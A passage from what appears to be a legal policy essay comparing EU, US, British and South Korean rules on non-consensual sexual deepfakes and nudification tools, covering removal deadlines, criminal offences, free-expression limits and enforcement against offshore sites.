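Someone might later restore the missing ability by training a variant. Training one may be a significant modification, but downloading a finished variant takes little skill, and the regulation does not specify which of the two counts. The person who made the variant could be a provider in their own right if they supplied it as part of a business. Under the recitals, corrective measures must suit the way a developer released the system, so developers are presumably not expected to recall copies from private computers.

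### The American duty to remove images

The EU ban covers the tools and sets no deadline for removing a clip. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Digital Services Act nor EU data protection law sets one. If another "Chuttamalle" clip appeared, removal in the first days would matter more to Kapoor than a fine two years later.

The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, deals mainly with copies of an image. Platforms that mainly carry users' posts must remove the image within 48 hours of a request, and the person shown doesn't have to find out who made it or with what tool. But platforms don't have to look for cropped or re-edited versions, so the person may have to send many requests.

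The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate fake that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real image. For fakes of adults, prosecutors must show that publication caused harm or that the publisher intended harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor.

The criminal offence excludes anything the person "voluntarily exposed" in a public or commercial setting. A defendant might rely on this exclusion if the actor had once filmed a nude scene. The defence should fail for an invented scene, since the actor never exposed anything in it.

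Enforcement of the removal duty began only in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission's warning letters are not evidence that platforms meet the deadline. To judge whether they do, one would need to know how many removal requests each platform receives, how many it rejects and how long it takes to handle the rest.

The deadline may also lead platforms to remove lawful material. A platform risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. An actor's enemies could use this to get her real work taken down. The Act would be fairer if it required platforms to notify the person who posted an image and let them appeal.

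### Britain's offences

Britain punishes individuals more directly than the EU ban does. In England and Wales, it is a crime to intentionally create an intimate image of another adult, or ask someone to create one, without that adult's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Only magistrates' courts can try these offences (Bailie, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, 2026). The offences took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. This followed pressure that Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes to the Grok controversy.

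Someone in London who made an explicit edit could not avoid liability by calling it a hobby, and prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone else had seen it. The image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, as the solicitor Holder explains, so the offence does not cover an ordinary cartoon.

British law may also cover some edits that the EU ban leaves out. Its earlier offence of sharing intimate images applies to pictures that show someone's breasts, genitals or buttocks covered only by underwear, or an act that a reasonable person would consider sexual. If courts read the new offence the same way, it could apply to an edit that puts an actress in her underwear, and perhaps to the groping in the arrest videos. An edit that only lowers a neckline slightly would still be lawful.

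A second offence, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a "thing" for use in generating such images. The offence has been in force since 29 June and carries up to three years in prison. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which seems to include model weights on their own. Directors and managers can also be guilty if they agreed to what their company did.

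Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person would consider the thing "for use as" a generator of intimate images. A nudification tool easily meets that test, but a general video model may not, even if some users misuse it. A defendant can also avoid conviction by proving they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. The word "all" makes this stricter than the EU's requirement of reasonable and adequate safeguards.

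The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police advice on this offence in October. The same Act requires platforms to remove material within 48 hours, like the American law, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

Britain therefore has rules for the maker, the tool and the copies. The EU is moving in that direction, since its member states have until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. South Korea has gone further than either, and Bailie reports that people there can go to prison for up to three years for possessing or even watching such material. That seems excessive for a viewer who comes across a microdrama advertisement and cannot know that the scene is fake.

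British ministers are considering more changes, and on the day the EU ban took effect they asked for evidence on emerging kinds of abuse (Ministry of Justice, *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse*, 2026). Suggestive edits would be a good subject for that review, though an offence broad enough to cover every altered pose would also criminalise much harmless editing.

### Are the tests too vague?

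A developer facing a fine of 7% of turnover has good reason to want clearer words than "reasonable" and "adequate". Companies also have to obey the ban for at least five weeks before they can read the final guidelines. The European Commission published only a draft on the day the ban took effect, and the public can comment on it until 8 January 2027.

A precise list of compulsory filters would be easier to follow, but it would soon be out of date. It would also let a company comply by using a filter known not to work. The flexible wording is better for safeguards, as long as the Commission explains what it expects from a university team as well as from Google.

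The lack of a definition of sexually explicit activity is harder to defend. Lawmakers could have written one, because new technology does not change what counts as sex. Until the guidelines or a court define the term, a cautious provider will probably block many ordinary love scenes.

### Free expression

According to the European Union's recitals, the ban interferes with free expression but is "closely tailored". It covers only realistic material about identifiable people who have not consented. Cartoons, written stories and most suggestive pictures remain lawful. The deliberate gap for suggestive edits is therefore part of the ban's defence against the free-expression objection.

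The ban has no exception for satire, journalism or art. A campaigner who mocked a president with a realistic nude video would break it, although a drawing of the same scene would be lawful. This restriction is real but small. The campaigner can still make the political point, and the president has the same interest as anyone else in not appearing in fake pornography.

Dead people are a more difficult case for film-makers because they can't give explicit consent, and the text does not specify whether their families can give it for them. If the ban covers the dead, a production could not use AI to put a dead actor into a nude scene, even with the approval of the actor's estate. EU data protection law doesn't apply to the dead, which suggests that "natural person" may mean only the living. The guidelines should clarify whether the ban covers dead people.

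The larger risk to expression is that providers may block lawful nudity, such as a childbirth scene, to protect themselves. The Commission could reduce this risk by stating that providers may rely on a production's written evidence of consent, even if it occasionally turns out to be forged.

### Services outside Europe

Providers that offer AI systems in the EU must obey the Act wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The same principle applies to foreign cars and medicines. Some people object to Brussels regulating companies in California or Shenzhen, but a provider that dislikes the rule can stay out of the European market or offer a more limited version there, as Google already does with Gemini Omni.

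The rule is harder to enforce against a company that ignores it. Shultz and colleagues write that most of the harm comes from small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images online at the time. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's biography or portrait.

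A gateway page contains no AI system, so the ban may not cover it. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the ban to such pages and to the misuse of open-weight models. They would also require search engines to remove all results for sites the authorities have seized, and require app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they serve.

Requiring intermediaries to refuse nudification tools is probably the most practical way to deal with offshore operators, because even an anonymous operator needs customers and a way to receive their money. On 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep these tools from reaching users. It made the request under the Digital Services Act, which already applies to these companies. Unlike the pressure that payment firms put on a hosting site in 2025, a legal duty could specify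 the services that companies must refuse and give wrongly excluded businesses a way to appeal.
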